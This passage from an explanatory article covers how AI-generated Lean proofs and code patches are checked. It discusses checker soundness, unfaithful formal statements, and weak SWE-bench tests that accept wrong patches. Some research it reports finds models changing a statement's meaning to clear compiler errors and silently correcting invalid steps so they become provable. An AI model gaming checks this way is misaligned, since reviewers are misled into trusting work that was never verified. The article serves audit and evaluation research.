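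Speed is becoming a problem too. One Lean project already has more than 50 million lines, and people are proposing libraries of over a billion. De Moura says the current way of running external checkers does not scale to such sizes. Without faster methods, the largest AI-generated proofs could get the fewest independent checks.

### Proving that a checker is sound

A checker can accept a false statement because its program has a bug or because its logic is contradictory. Thomas Hales, the mathematician who proved the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to pack spheres, addresses the second risk in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026).

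Lean's logic is a form of type theory. Hales points to a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner, which showed how to translate standard set theory into a closely related type theory. Werner also translated a version of that type theory back into set theory, with extra axioms for certain very large infinite sets. A contradiction in that version would produce a contradiction in the extended set theory, which most mathematicians would find very surprising. This is a good reason to trust the logic's design, but it does not protect against programming mistakes, and de Moura classifies the Collatz bug as one.

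Breitner made the same distinction, as he thought the theory behind Lean's approach to nested types had always been plausible and that the bugs came from the complicated bookkeeping needed to implement it. Some people doubted the whole approach after the Collatz case.

To address both worries, Breitner wanted a checker that came with a proof of its own soundness. On 30 July he asked Claude to modify nanoda so that it would use a simple system of set theory to justify every step. The certifying algorithms described earlier take the same approach, but here the evidence was so bulky that the checker was too slow for practical use, and Breitner dropped it after a few weeks.

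The checker that followed, con-leche, has one proof that covers everything it will ever accept. The proof shows that any collection of definitions and theorems that con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

- The model assigns a set to every type and an element of that set to every term of the type.
- Since statements are types in Lean, a proof of a statement corresponds to an element of the statement's set.
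- `False` is a type with no terms, and its set is empty.
- A proof of `False` would have to correspond to an element of the empty set, which is impossible, so con-leche never accepts one.

This rules out the kind of programming mistake behind the Collatz bug. con-leche still checks all of Lean's mathematics library in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

Users still have to trust that the set theory the proof assumes is consistent. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a consistent system as strong as Lean's cannot prove its own consistency. Users also have to trust Lean's official kernel, which checked the proof and could in principle have accepted a faulty one because of a bug. This reliance on Lean is only partly circular, because an attacker would need the soundness proof itself to exploit such a bug, and anyone can also check that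 proof with nanoda.

The proof covers con-leche's source code, but people run a compiled version. A fault in Lean's compiler, or in the library that handles very large numbers, could make the compiled program behave differently. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program called con-ron, and used a tool called Aeneas to prove that con-ron follows the same checking algorithm. A compiler bug would affect both programs in the same way only if it existed in the compilers for both languages. But if the soundness proof relied on a wrong assumption about Lean's logic, con-ron would have the same problem.

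| Checker | Language | Origin | What it could get wrong together with another checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | C++ | Lean's developers | Anything that lean4lean copied from it |
| nanoda | Rust | Written separately by Chris Bailey | Little, except on proofs built around a fault in each |
| lean4lean | Lean | Mario Carneiro, who followed the official kernel closely | Mistakes in the official kernel, such as the Collatz bug |
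| con-leche | Lean | Claude, supervised by Breitner | Effects of bugs in Lean's compiler, which lean4lean also uses |
| con-ron | Rust | AI translation of con-leche | Any error in con-leche's soundness proof |

Carneiro has been working for years on a similar proof for lean4lean. *Lean4Lean* (2026) reports that this work exposed a soundness bug, which has since been fixed. When Kumar published his project, the proof did not yet cover inductive types. De Moura believes that anyone trying to finish that part would have found the Collatz bug, because the proof would have failed there. Anyone writing a soundness proof has to deal with every case, including strange definitions that no ordinary user would write or tester would think of.

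### How much the kernel should do

Paulson thinks that Lean's developers made their task harder than necessary by building inductive types into the kernel. He prefers systems that start from very few principles, such as set theory or simple type theory, where the kernel needs only basic rules of logic and a few ways to form sets or functions. Users can then construct lists, trees and recursive functions from these and prove that they behave correctly. A mistake in such a construction makes a proof fail, but it cannot make the kernel accept a false theorem.

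Paulson also objects to storing proofs as large terms for other programs to check. He compares it to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown, only to find that the spare does not start either. In the 1970s Robin Milner designed a programming language in which "theorem" is a protected type of data. Only the kernel's functions can create a theorem, and each function carries out one rule of inference. A program that holds a theorem must therefore have derived it by valid steps, so there is no need to keep the derivation.

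Paulson recommends HOL Light or HOL4, two proof assistants with small kernels, to people who care most about soundness. He also suggests Candle, a version of HOL Light with a formal proof of correctness, which Kumar helped to write. Paulson admits that his own system, Isabelle, has had more soundness bugs than HOL Light and HOL4, though still few, and that constructing everything from basic principles is tedious for tool developers.

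The Collatz bug supports his view of large kernels, since it was in the code for nested types, which he would have kept out of the kernel. His objection to stored proofs is less convincing when the author may be hostile. Milner's method protects theorems from mistakes in the rest of the program, but an outsider who wants to repeat the check has to run the author's code again. With a stored proof, the outsider can copy a file to another computer and check it with a program that somebody else wrote. De Moura considers this separation one of the main advantages of proof terms, and it let strangers check the Riemann hypothesis proof without trusting its author's software.

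The two ideas are compatible, and Lean may adopt parts of both. Work on Breitner's abandoned checker produced a tool that constructs any of Lean's inductive types from five basic ones and proves that the rules for using the constructed type hold. Arthur Adjedj is simplifying the logic that Lean's kernel has to implement and writing smaller kernels, while Breitner updates con-leche's soundness proof to match the changes.

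## Audits of whether formal statements say what was meant

A proof checker without a single bug can still certify the wrong theorem, because it compares a proof with a formal statement and somebody has to write that statement. Kevin Buzzard gives an example on his blog, Xena. This is an equivalent version of it:

```lean
def FermatsLastTheorem : Prop :=
  ∀ a b c n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

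Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive cube is the sum of two positive cubes, and likewise for all higher powers. The Lean version looks the same, but Lean's natural numbers (ℕ) include 0, so the statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. It still compiles, because compiling a definition only checks that it is well formed. Its negation has a proof of about one line, which even a perfect checker would accept. A reader who relied on the definition's name would then conclude that Fermat's Last Theorem had been refuted in Lean.

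A formal statement is faithful if it means the same as the informal statement it formalizes. The kernel cannot check this because it never receives the informal one.

### Common ways to misstate a theorem

Ammanamanchi and colleagues collected misstatements from five sets of Lean problems that researchers use to test theorem-proving models. Some of the misstatements leave out a condition. For example, one competition problem is to prove that the midpoints between pairs of 997 points in a plane include at least 1,991 different points. An early Lean version did not require the 997 points to be distinct. If they all coincide, there is only one midpoint, so that version is false.

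Leaving out a condition can also make a theorem too easy. A textbook exercise asks for a proof that every group with 312 elements has a certain kind of subgroup for some prime p that divides 312. The Lean version doesn't require p to be prime, so p = 1 satisfies it trivially.

Buzzard's mistake in the Fermat example was using the wrong domain. In another problem, the sum of a(d) over all divisors d of n equals 2ⁿ for every positive n, and the task is to prove that n divides a(n). The Lean version also allows n = 0. Lean's library gives 0 an empty set of divisors, so the sum is 0, while 2⁰ is 1. No sequence can satisfy the assumption, so the theorem is vacuous, meaning that it is trivially true. Statements are often vacuous because their assumptions contradict one another.

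Subtraction in ℕ can change what a statement means, because ℕ has no negative numbers and Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0. One exercise asks when t² − 12t + 180 equals 160, for t from 1 to 6. The answer is t = 2, since 4 − 24 + 180 = 160. In ℕ, however, 4 − 24 is 0 and the total is 180, so a formal statement that gives the correct answer is false. Lean also defines division by zero and the square root of a negative number as 0.

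Contradictory assumptions can be hard to see. In one problem, N is the minimal period of an infinite repeating word, and the Lean version assumes that no number smaller than N is a period. But zero is smaller than N, and shifting a word by zero places leaves it unchanged, so zero is a period and the assumption is impossible. The kernel correctly accepts a model's proof, printed by Ammanamanchi and colleagues, that derives a contradiction from this assumption and never deals with the actual problem.

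A successful proof is good evidence that no mistake has made the formal statement false, because nobody can prove a false statement. Failed attempts to prove one may also lead someone to the mistake. But a proof is no evidence against mistakes that make the statement weaker or vacuous, since these make a proof easier to find and the checker accepts it.

Auditors can misjudge a statement too. Ammanamanchi and colleagues' main example of a missing condition is a linear algebra exercise whose Lean version omits the condition "finite-dimensional". They write that the theorem needs this condition, but the proof only requires every subspace to have a complement. The axiom of choice, one of Lean's standard axioms, guarantees this in infinite dimensions as well, so the Lean statement is true and more general than the exercise.

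### Searching five benchmarks for defects

Ammanamanchi and colleagues searched on a larger scale with programs that look for risky patterns, such as subtraction in ℕ. When a program finds one, it tries to prove from the problem's assumptions that the bad case cannot occur, and reports a finding only if the proof attempt fails. Other programs try small values as counterexamples or try to derive a contradiction from the assumptions. The programs produced 4,833 findings on 13 versions of the five benchmarks, with about 10,000 problems in total. For 398 of these findings, they also produced a machine-checkable certificate.

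Neither number is a count of faulty problems. Several of the 13 versions are copies of the same benchmark, and two contain identical statements. Most findings are only warnings, including 1,518 about possible division by zero. Ammanamanchi and colleagues labelled 55 warnings by hand and found that 42 were real problems. Half of the 398 certified findings are extra axioms in one benchmark, ProverBench, and another 79 came from the search for counterexamples.

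Defects in formal statements can raise or lower a model's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 problems with certified defects and gave both versions to two small theorem-proving models. Neither model solved any of the original problems, which were unprovable. After the corrections, one model solved three and the other solved two. Repairing statements in the ProofNet benchmark that were too weak lowered the models' pass rates. The effects of these two kinds of defect can partly cancel out, so a plausible overall score doesn't show that a benchmark is sound.

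### Translations that compile

People now regularly ask models to translate new statements, not just those in fixed benchmarks. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) asked eight AI systems to translate 227 statements from four university textbooks into Lean, without proving them. The researchers accepted a translation if it compiled and two models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, both graded its faithfulness at least 9 out of 10. The most successful system was an agent based on GPT-5.2 that could search Lean's library and read compiler errors. Its translations compiled for 87.2 percent of the statements but were accepted for only 57.7 percent.

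The judges also made mistakes. Three human reviewers read all 67 translations that compiled but that the judges did not accept, and a majority found 54 of them unfaithful and 13 faithful. An expert checked 70 accepted translations and disagreed with the judges on three. After correction for both kinds of error, about 61 percent of the agent's translations were faithful, and roughly a quarter of the statements became Lean code that compiled but meant something else.

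Letting the model see compiler errors widened this gap. Without any tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 translations that compiled, and the judges accepted 45. With compiler feedback alone, 203 compiled and the judges accepted 127. The number of translations that compiled but failed the judges rose from 9 to 76. A model can use the feedback to remove an error message by changing what the statement means.

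Newer models do much better. With one attempt at each statement and no tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced translations that compiled about 95 percent of the time. GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted each model's translations of 83 percent of the statements. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol then reviewed the 54 rejected translations and attributed only four to translation errors. This is encouraging, but Opus was partly reviewing its own work, nobody checked the accepted translations, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training.

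A judge becomes less useful as translators improve because, by Bayes' rule, a larger share of its rejections are wrong. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10 percent of faithful translations and misses 10 percent of unfaithful ones. If 30 percent of the translations are unfaithful, 79 percent of its rejections are correct, but that falls to 8 percent if only 1 percent are unfaithful.

### Lean code that proves something else

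A Lean theorem may faithfully state a result from a paper, but not the result readers think it states. OpenAI's October papers came with Lean code for 290 results. By Buzzard's count, the code for about 38 of these does not state the paper's main theorem. For example, Paper 194 proves Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4.

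OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, and Buzzard's impression is that it released the papers before some of the formal proofs were complete. A paper may therefore come with Lean code even though its main theorem has not been checked.

Labels on a website can also mislead readers about what has been proved. Mickus and Petkevičius (2026), in *ProofVMM*, audited ten Lean projects from a campaign to find faster ways of multiplying large integers. The hosting platform marks five as "Proved", but only three establish the full claim. The other two prove it only for particular numbers.

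### The Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and a famous problem is whether a smooth flow can break down after a finite time. OpenAI proved that it can, and published a written proof along with a Lean proof. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) accept that the Lean proof establishes the theorem, but argue that it doesn't check the written proof, because the two differ.

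Lean can accept a formal version of a written proof even when the written proof is wrong. In a simple example, ChatGPT was given a false proof that the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1, and asked to write the argument in Lean. The theorem is true, but the written proof factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², when the correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). ChatGPT used the correct factorisation instead, and Lean accepted the resulting valid proof.

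Lemma 8.6 of the Navier–Stokes paper bounds the solution of an auxiliary equation. The written version controls m derivatives of the solution using m + 4 derivatives of the input. The corresponding Lean theorem requires m + 5, so it is weaker than the lemma in the paper.

This difference looks harmless. The solution is a sum of waves, one for each point k of a two-dimensional grid. By an estimate in the paper, solving the equation multiplies each wave by at most a constant times 1 + |k|. Four extra derivatives of the input shrink each wave by a factor of (1 + |k|)⁴, which leaves terms of size 1/(1 + |k|)³. In two dimensions, such a sum is finite whenever the exponent is greater than 2, so four extra derivatives are enough, one fewer than the Lean proof uses.

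Bastounis and colleagues' other example, inequality (10.19), is harder to dismiss. It bounds a pressure term that arises when comparing two solutions. The written bound depends on one measure of the difference between their velocities. The Lean bound also depends on how quickly that difference varies in space, and it is proved differently. Neither bound clearly implies the other, so the Lean check could miss a gap in the written argument at this point. They don't claim to have found one.

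Mickus and Petkevičius point out that an odd intermediate lemma cannot make a faithful main statement false if the kernel has accepted the complete proof, so none of this casts doubt on the theorem itself. An auditor needs to read the main statement and the definitions it depends on, and can ignore proved lemmas. But a mathematician who wants to use Lemma 8.6 in another paper cannot cite the Lean proof for the four-derivative bound, and a student who learns the method from the paper relies on an argument that the kernel never checked.

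### Is faithful translation harder than the halting problem?

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI system can translate every mathematical text faithfully, because doing so is harder than any computational problem, including the halting problem. Their example is a textbook that lists polynomial equations, each with a parameter n and several unknowns. The textbook's author picks one equation, defines N as the smallest n for which it has no solution in natural numbers, sets r = 1/(N + 1), and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

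The remark is trivial if r exists, but r exists only if some n leaves the equation without a solution. The argument continues as follows:

- Deciding whether an arbitrary equation of this kind has a solution is as hard as the halting problem.
- Deciding whether some n leaves it without a solution is harder still. Even a machine that could solve the halting problem could not always do it.
- A faithful translator must translate the remark if r exists and refuse if it does not, so it would have to decide this question for every equation.

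The decision becomes harder, without limit, as definitions get more complicated. Lean provides no protection, because its function for the smallest element of a set returns 0 when the set is empty. For the equation x + y = n, every n has the solution x = n and y = 0, so the set of n without a solution is empty and N does not exist. Lean still sets N to 0 and r to 1, and the remark compiles.

The conclusion depends on requiring the translator to refuse when r doesn't exist. A translator could instead state the author's hidden assumption and write "if some n leaves the equation without a solution, then …", without knowing whether such an n exists. Deciding whether the assumption holds is part of the mathematics, and it would be just as hard for the textbook's author or a human translator.

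Like Rice's theorem, this result is about all cases together. It rules out a translator that always decides correctly, but doesn't show how likely a particular translation is to be wrong. Experts could check the one-line Lean statement of the Riemann hypothesis without a method that works for every statement, and the theorem doesn't make the misstated Fermat example harder to spot.

Default values are a greater practical danger in long texts, where they can go unnoticed in many definitions and few people read them all. Bastounis and colleagues report that in spring 2026 Meta announced Lean translations of 26 textbooks, with 45,000 verified declarations. Jack McCarthy, who took part in a discussion of the project among Lean users, examined a book for which Meta reported translating 56 percent of the target statements, and could not find a translated statement without a fatal error. Meta had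 relied mainly on other AI systems to check that the translations were faithful.

### Trying to refute a statement or show that it is vacuous

Someone who translates an accepted theorem into Lean can try to prove the negation of the Lean version. If they succeed, the translation is almost certainly wrong. In the Fermat example, setting a = b = c = 0 and n = 3 proves the negation.

In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) tested whether translation systems silently correct mistakes. They took 12,784 steps from correct solutions to mathematics problems and had a model alter each one to make it invalid. Eight systems translated the steps into Lean, and a theorem prover tried to prove or refute each translation. If the prover proved the translation of an invalid step, the translation system had corrected the mistake.

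One altered step involved a real number x with 3ˣ = 5. Kimina, a model trained to translate mathematics into Lean, declared x a natural number, though it had correctly declared x a real number when translating the original step. No natural number satisfies the equation, so the invalid step became a vacuous theorem. All four specialised systems often corrected mistakes silently, and those that handled valid steps best did so most often. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7, made silent corrections much less often. Training a system to produce provable statements may therefore make it worse at representing false ones.

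The test cannot show that a translation is faithful. Cornish and colleagues note that a system would pass perfectly if it translated every valid step as 0 = 0 and every invalid step as 0 = 1. The prover may also fail to prove or disprove a translation.

A vacuous statement passes the negation test because it is true, so it needs a separate check. Ammanamanchi and colleagues' program tries to derive a contradiction from the assumptions, but its methods are mostly limited to simple arithmetic. Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, instead take a finished proof, replace the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder, and run the proof again. If Lean still accepts it, the proof works for any conclusion, and the assumptions probably contradict one another. The check misses vacuous theorems whose proofs reach the conclusion without using the contradiction.

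Another approach is to test what a formal statement implies. The misstated Fermat theorem implies that 0³ + 0³ ≠ 0³, and the real theorem does not. In *The Faithfulness Gap*, a workshop paper, Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) have a model propose such test claims from the informal text and use Lean to check how they relate to the formal statement. In their tests, this method detected 89.6 percent of altered statements with 3 percent false alarms, while a model acting as judge detected 63.3 percent. But a model that misreads the informal text may propose the wrong test claims.

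### A contradiction that back-translation missed

In back-translation, one model translates the Lean code into English without seeing the original text, so it can't read the intended meaning into the code. Another model then compares the translation with the original. Bastounis and colleagues object that somebody must then check the English version too.

Mei and Douglas found a case where the method failed. They are translating a standard reference work on mathematical functions into Lean. The Fresnel integral is a function of complex numbers, and entry 7.13.5 gives approximate positions for its zeros that have positive real and imaginary parts. The reference work lists these zeros in order of distance from the origin. The Lean version assumed that the list contains all of these zeros and that their real parts increase from one to the next.

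These assumptions contradict each other. Some zeros have real parts arbitrarily close to 0, so at least one has a smaller real part than the first zero on the list. That zero would have to appear later in the list, where all the real parts are larger.

Back-translation did not catch the error in this statement. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 also missed it when they compared the Lean code directly with the original, and Lean accepted a proof. A review of the proof exposed the contradiction and prompted Mei and Douglas to develop their vacuity check. The check was the only method in their comparison that caught the error, but they had designed it with this case in mind.

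They also check formulas numerically where possible, by evaluating both sides at sample points. The table compares the error rates of their full set of checks with those of single models on three collections of labelled statements. The figure before the slash is the share of accepted statements that were wrong, and the figure after it is the share of correct statements that were rejected.

| Method | Mei and Douglas's own collection | Data from Zhang and colleagues | ProofNet |
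|---|---|---|---|
| Model review, numerical and vacuity checks | 4.8% / 45.1% | 1.9% / 38.4% | 9.2% / 14.7% |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 15.7% / 17.6% | 4.4% / 11.4% | 14.8% / 8.0% |
| Opus 4.6 alone | 31.0% / 12.1% | 9.2% / 3.3% | 21.4% / 0.6% |

The combined checks accept fewer wrong statements, partly because they reject many more statements of every kind. In Zhang and colleagues' data, however, the numerical check flagged 41 statements labelled "correct", and expert review found a real defect in every one.

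Most of these defects were in the textbooks. One passage states a bound on certain sums, and the Lean translation reproduces it exactly. For the function eᶻ, however, the bound requires |z| ≤ C|z|² for some fixed C, which fails when z is close to 0. Every model accepted the statement. Comparing the translation with the textbook could not have exposed the error, because both contain it.

### Trusted definitions and human readers

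Statements that use only definitions from Mathlib are the easiest to check, because experts have already reviewed those definitions and a reader needs to examine only a few new lines. Some subjects need definitions that Mathlib lacks. Buzzard mentions a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that depends on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib.

Human readers disagree even about short statements. One textbook claim in Zhang and colleagues' study is that a nonempty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under multiplication and inverses. The Lean translation doesn't require the matrices to have inverses. Lean defines a missing inverse as the zero matrix, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition but does not contain the identity. Three reviewers gave this translation 10, 5 and 2 points out of 10. In another case,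 most reviewers approved a translation that omitted the condition a ≤ b, and Lean later confirmed that the statement was false without it.

An unexpectedly easy proof can reveal a mistake in a formal statement that readers have missed. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe how Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic, found a trivial proof of the Lean version of Problem 124 from a list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Until then, nobody had noticed that the Lean version was weaker than what Erdős had intended.

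A formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups would rule out some mistakes in the definitions but not others. If the Lean library defined a sporadic group wrongly, the real group would be missing from the classification's list, so the statement would be false and unprovable. But if the library defined an infinite family too broadly, the statement would be easier to prove, and only someone who read the definition would find the mistake.

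## Audits of hidden test suites in coding benchmarks

Most software has no formal statement of what it should do, so people judge it by running tests. The best-known hidden test suites for AI-written code belong to SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models try to fix real problems in existing programs. Several groups have re-examined patches that passed its tests and found that many were wrong. Auditors have also found tests that reject correct patches, both in SWE-bench and in its intended successor, SWE-bench Pro.

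### How SWE-bench marks a patch

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) takes its tasks from GitHub, a website where programmers develop software together. Users report bugs or request features in "issues", and developers respond with pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can merge into the program. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. After trial runs, 2,294 tasks remained.

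The model receives the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes a patch, which is a set of edits. It does not receive the developer's own solution (the reference patch) or the tests that came with it. A script then applies the model's patch and runs two groups of tests:

- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass with the reference patch. They check whether the patch resolves the issue.
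- Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the reference patch. They check whether the patch breaks something that used to work.

A patch has to pass all of a task's tests. A typical task has about 50 tests for existing behaviour, but 60 percent of tasks have only one fail-to-pass test.

Suppose an issue reports that `is_leap(1900)` returns true. A developer corrects the function and adds a test for 1900 to the existing tests for 2020, 2023 and 2024. A patch that treats every century year as a common year passes all four tests but is wrong about 2000. The developer wrote the new test to confirm her own fix, which handled 2000 correctly, but the benchmark uses the test to judge any fix a model might write.

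Most audits use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI released in 2024 after 93 developers screened the original benchmark. According to *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), the screening targeted vague issues and tests that were too specific or unrelated to the issue. Those faults mainly cause false rejects. Missing tests are much harder for a reviewer to notice.

### One in five accepted patches

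*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) retested patches from the 30 highest-ranked AI agents on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025. Stronger tests rejected 2,184 (19.78 percent) of the 11,041 patches that the benchmark's own tests had accepted. The top agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent, which moved it to fifth place.

One of the tasks concerns Django, a toolkit for building websites, and the way it passes a password to a database program. The new code has to put the password in an environment variable, a named piece of text that one program hands to another. In simplified form, the reference patch does this:

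```python
env['PGPASSWORD'] = str(passwd)
```

Twenty-five of the accepted patches left out the conversion to text:

```python
env['PGPASSWORD'] = passwd
```

The two lines do the same thing when the password is already text, such as "secret", and the original test used only text passwords. If a site's settings give the password as the number 123456, the second version fails because environment variables must be text. The stronger suite includes a numeric password and rejects all 25 patches.

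Yu, Cao and colleagues call this a semantic blind spot. The original test runs the faulty line, so a coverage report would show nothing missing, but the fault doesn't affect the result for the input the test uses. In a coverage gap, however, the tests never run the affected code. *Are Benchmark Tests Strong Enough?* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from another Django task. Resolving the issue changes the output of `escape()`, which `urlize()` has to reverse before turning web addresses into links. One agent updated only `escape()`, and its patch passed because the developer's tests never sent the new output through `urlize()`.

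The 19.78 percent is the share of accepted patches that were wrong. The false-accept rate, which is the share of wrong patches that the tests accept, can be roughly estimated. Thirty agents with 500 tasks each make 15,000 attempts, of which the original tests rejected 3,959. If all of those were wrong, and so were the 2,184 accepted patches that the stronger tests identified as wrong, the original tests accepted about 36 percent of all wrong patches. On the same assumptions, 59 percent of all patches were correct, compared with 80 percent of those that passed. Most of the confidence in an accepted patch therefore came from the agents' general ability, and the tests added a moderate amount.

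### Using wrong patches to find weak tests

A mutant is a deliberately altered, wrong version of a program. If a mutant passes all the tests, it shows exactly what they fail to check. Traditional tools make mutants mechanically, for example by replacing "less than" with "at most". Yu, Cao and colleagues instead had GPT-5 write mutants that resemble plausible attempts at a fix. Their method has four steps:

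1. The model writes extra tests, including some for code near the fix that the existing tests never run.
2. It alters the reference patch so that the program is subtly wrong but still passes the benchmark's original tests.
3. Three model judgments, decided by majority, determine whether the mutant concerns the issue and really behaves differently from the reference patch.
4. If such a mutant also passes the extra tests, the model writes a test that the reference patch passes and the mutant fails.

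One mutant comes from Astropy, a library for astronomers. Astropy reads a file format in which "NO" marks a missing value, and the issue is a request to accept the word in any mix of upper and lower case. The reference patch converts the word to capitals before comparing it. The mutant accepts only "NO" and "no", the only spellings in the developer's tests. A test with "No" distinguishes the mutant from the reference patch.

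Just asking the model for more tests exposed wrong patches on 190 of the 500 tasks. Covering the remaining lines raised this only to 198, while the mutants raised it to 251. The method also exposed wrong patches on 97 of 150 tasks sampled from SWE-bench Pro, which shows that tests can be weak even in a benchmark that is much harder for agents.

Li and colleagues used mutants to measure how common the gaps are. On 77 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, at least one mutant passed every existing test. This figure counts tasks on which a wrong patch could pass, so it does not show how often submitted patches wrongly pass. Li and colleagues had shown the tests to the model that wrote most of the mutants and asked it for versions likely to pass them. These mutants survived on 380 tasks, while mechanically generated ones survived on only 50. The tests are therefore much weaker against someone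 looking for a gap than against small random changes.

Two of the researchers then examined a sample of tasks with surviving mutants to find out what the tests had missed:

| Weakness | Share of sampled tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too few inputs | 55.8% | A test tries one security setting and ignores the others |
| Only some of the changed code runs | 19.5% | A test checks a customised version of a feature but not the default |
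| The test checks too little of the result | 16.9% | A test compares the contents of a page but not whether the program returned a page object |
| The test runs in an unrealistically clean setting | 7.8% | The database password variable is never already set |

Li and colleagues kept 1,014 new tests for 211 tasks. The new tests lowered the scores of ten leading agents by 4.2 to 9.0 percent, a smaller effect than in *SWE-ABS*. Li and colleagues used a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, and stricter automatic filters for the new tests, so their tests may have missed more wrong patches or wrongly rejected fewer correct ones.

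### Why earlier audits found different rates

The problem was already familiar from smaller benchmarks. HumanEval consists of 164 short Python functions for models to write, and originally had an average of 9.6 tests for each. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) raised that average to 764 in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* They had ChatGPT propose difficult inputs, altered these automatically to produce many more, and compared each program's output with a reference solution's. The largest drop in pass rates was between 19.3 and 28.9 percent, depending on how many attempts a model was allowed.

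For example, the extra tests caught an error in a ChatGPT program that was supposed to return the items two lists share, in sorted order. The program sorted the items and then converted them to a set, a Python data type that does not keep its items in order. It passed the original tests because small numbers such as 2, 3 and 4 happened to come out in order, but 1, 6 and 8 come out as 8, 1, 6.

On SWE-bench, Yu, Zhu and colleagues used GPT-4o to write new tests and found gaps in 26 of the 500 Verified tasks. They also found a fault in the script that reads the test results. When Django printed a test's name on one line and a description ending in "ok" on the next, the script mistook the description for the name. After correcting this and similar faults, they found 79 wrong patches on SWE-bench Verified that the benchmark had marked as passing. With the new tests as well, they identified 345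 wrong patches across Verified and a smaller version of the benchmark. As with the Lean evaluation script that missed a gap in a proof, the software that read the results was faulty, and better tests would not have fixed it.

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developer changed in the pull request. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran all the project's test files on accepted patches from three agents, and 7.8 percent of the patches failed. They then had a model try to write tests for each patch that would pass with either the agent's patch or the reference patch, but not both. It succeeded for 29.6 percent of the patches.

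A difference in behaviour is not always an error, so Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 to be certainly wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51. Counting only the certain errors, they estimate that 11 percent of all accepted patches were wrong. If every undecided patch were wrong too, the estimate would rise to about 31 percent. Li and colleagues later cited the 29.6 percent as the share of incorrect patches, but the manual inspection does not support that interpretation.

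The percentages from these audits have different denominators:

| Audit of SWE-bench Verified | Accepted patches considered | Share judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, all developer tests | 877 from three agents | 7.8% |
| Wang and colleagues, estimate after inspection | the same 877 | 11.0% |
| Yu, Zhu and colleagues, new tests | 584, all on the 26 tasks with known gaps | 15.7% |
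| The same tests, rerun by Yu, Cao and colleagues | 11,041 from 30 agents | 1.0% |
| Yu, Cao and colleagues, stronger tests | the same 11,041 | 19.8% |

The two rows for the tests from *UTBoost* show how much the choice of patches matters. About one in six patches for tasks with known gaps was wrong, while the same tests rejected about one in a hundred of all accepted patches. The agents in the later audit were also newer and may have made fewer of the mistakes those tests catch.

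The rest of the difference comes mostly from how hard each group searched for mistakes that the existing tests would miss. *UTBoost* wrote tests without first identifying those mistakes, while *SWE-ABS* aimed many of its tests at particular mutants. A higher figure can therefore result from a better search or from new tests that are too strict, rather than from worse patches.

### When the stronger tests are wrong

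All these audits rely heavily on the reference solution. They generally keep a new test only if the reference passes it, or use the reference's output as the expected answer. If the reference is wrong, a new test can reject a correct program, and Liu and colleagues found errors in some of HumanEval's reference solutions. Even a correct reference does some things the task doesn't ask for, and a test can reject correct programs that don't do the same.

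One of the new tests in *SWE-ABS* rejected patches that fixed a crash but displayed longer text than the developer's fix did. Pytest, a tool for running tests, crashed under a strict setting when it had to display binary data. The developer's fix converts the data safely and shortens the displayed text to 42 characters. The issue does not mention a length, and the conversion function allows 240 characters by default, but the generated test required at most 42.

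Yu, Cao and colleagues inspected the new tests by hand and found such demands in 53 of the 500 tasks. They corrected those tests before calculating their main results. Without those 53 tasks, the stronger tests still reject 1,683 patches, or 15.2 percent of the total, so most of the effect does not depend on the corrections.

Li and colleagues tried to filter out excessive demands automatically. They rewrote each reference patch without changing what it does, for example by renaming variables or replacing one kind of loop with another, and discarded any test that a rewritten version failed. This filter removes tests that depend on how the code is written, but it would not remove the 42-character test, because every rewritten version would still shorten the text to 42 characters. They relied on a model's judgment for demands of that kind.

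*SWE-ABS* summarises the issue as asking only for a different way of passing the password to the database program. The reference patch adds the conversion to text. A maintainer would probably want the program to accept a numeric password, but someone who thinks passwords should always be text could reasonably call the 25 patches correct.

Wang and colleagues left about two-thirds of their sample undecided for this kind of reason. One task was to fix a crash that occurred when saving a chart to a file. The agent's patch leaves one part of the chart empty when the user reloads it, while the reference patch keeps that part available. The issue does not say which behavior is right. By contrast, Yu, Cao and colleagues assigned an error type to each of the 100 rejected patches they sampled. According to their conference slides for *SWE-ABS*, 46 percent have faulty logic and 29 percent are incomplete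 fixes.

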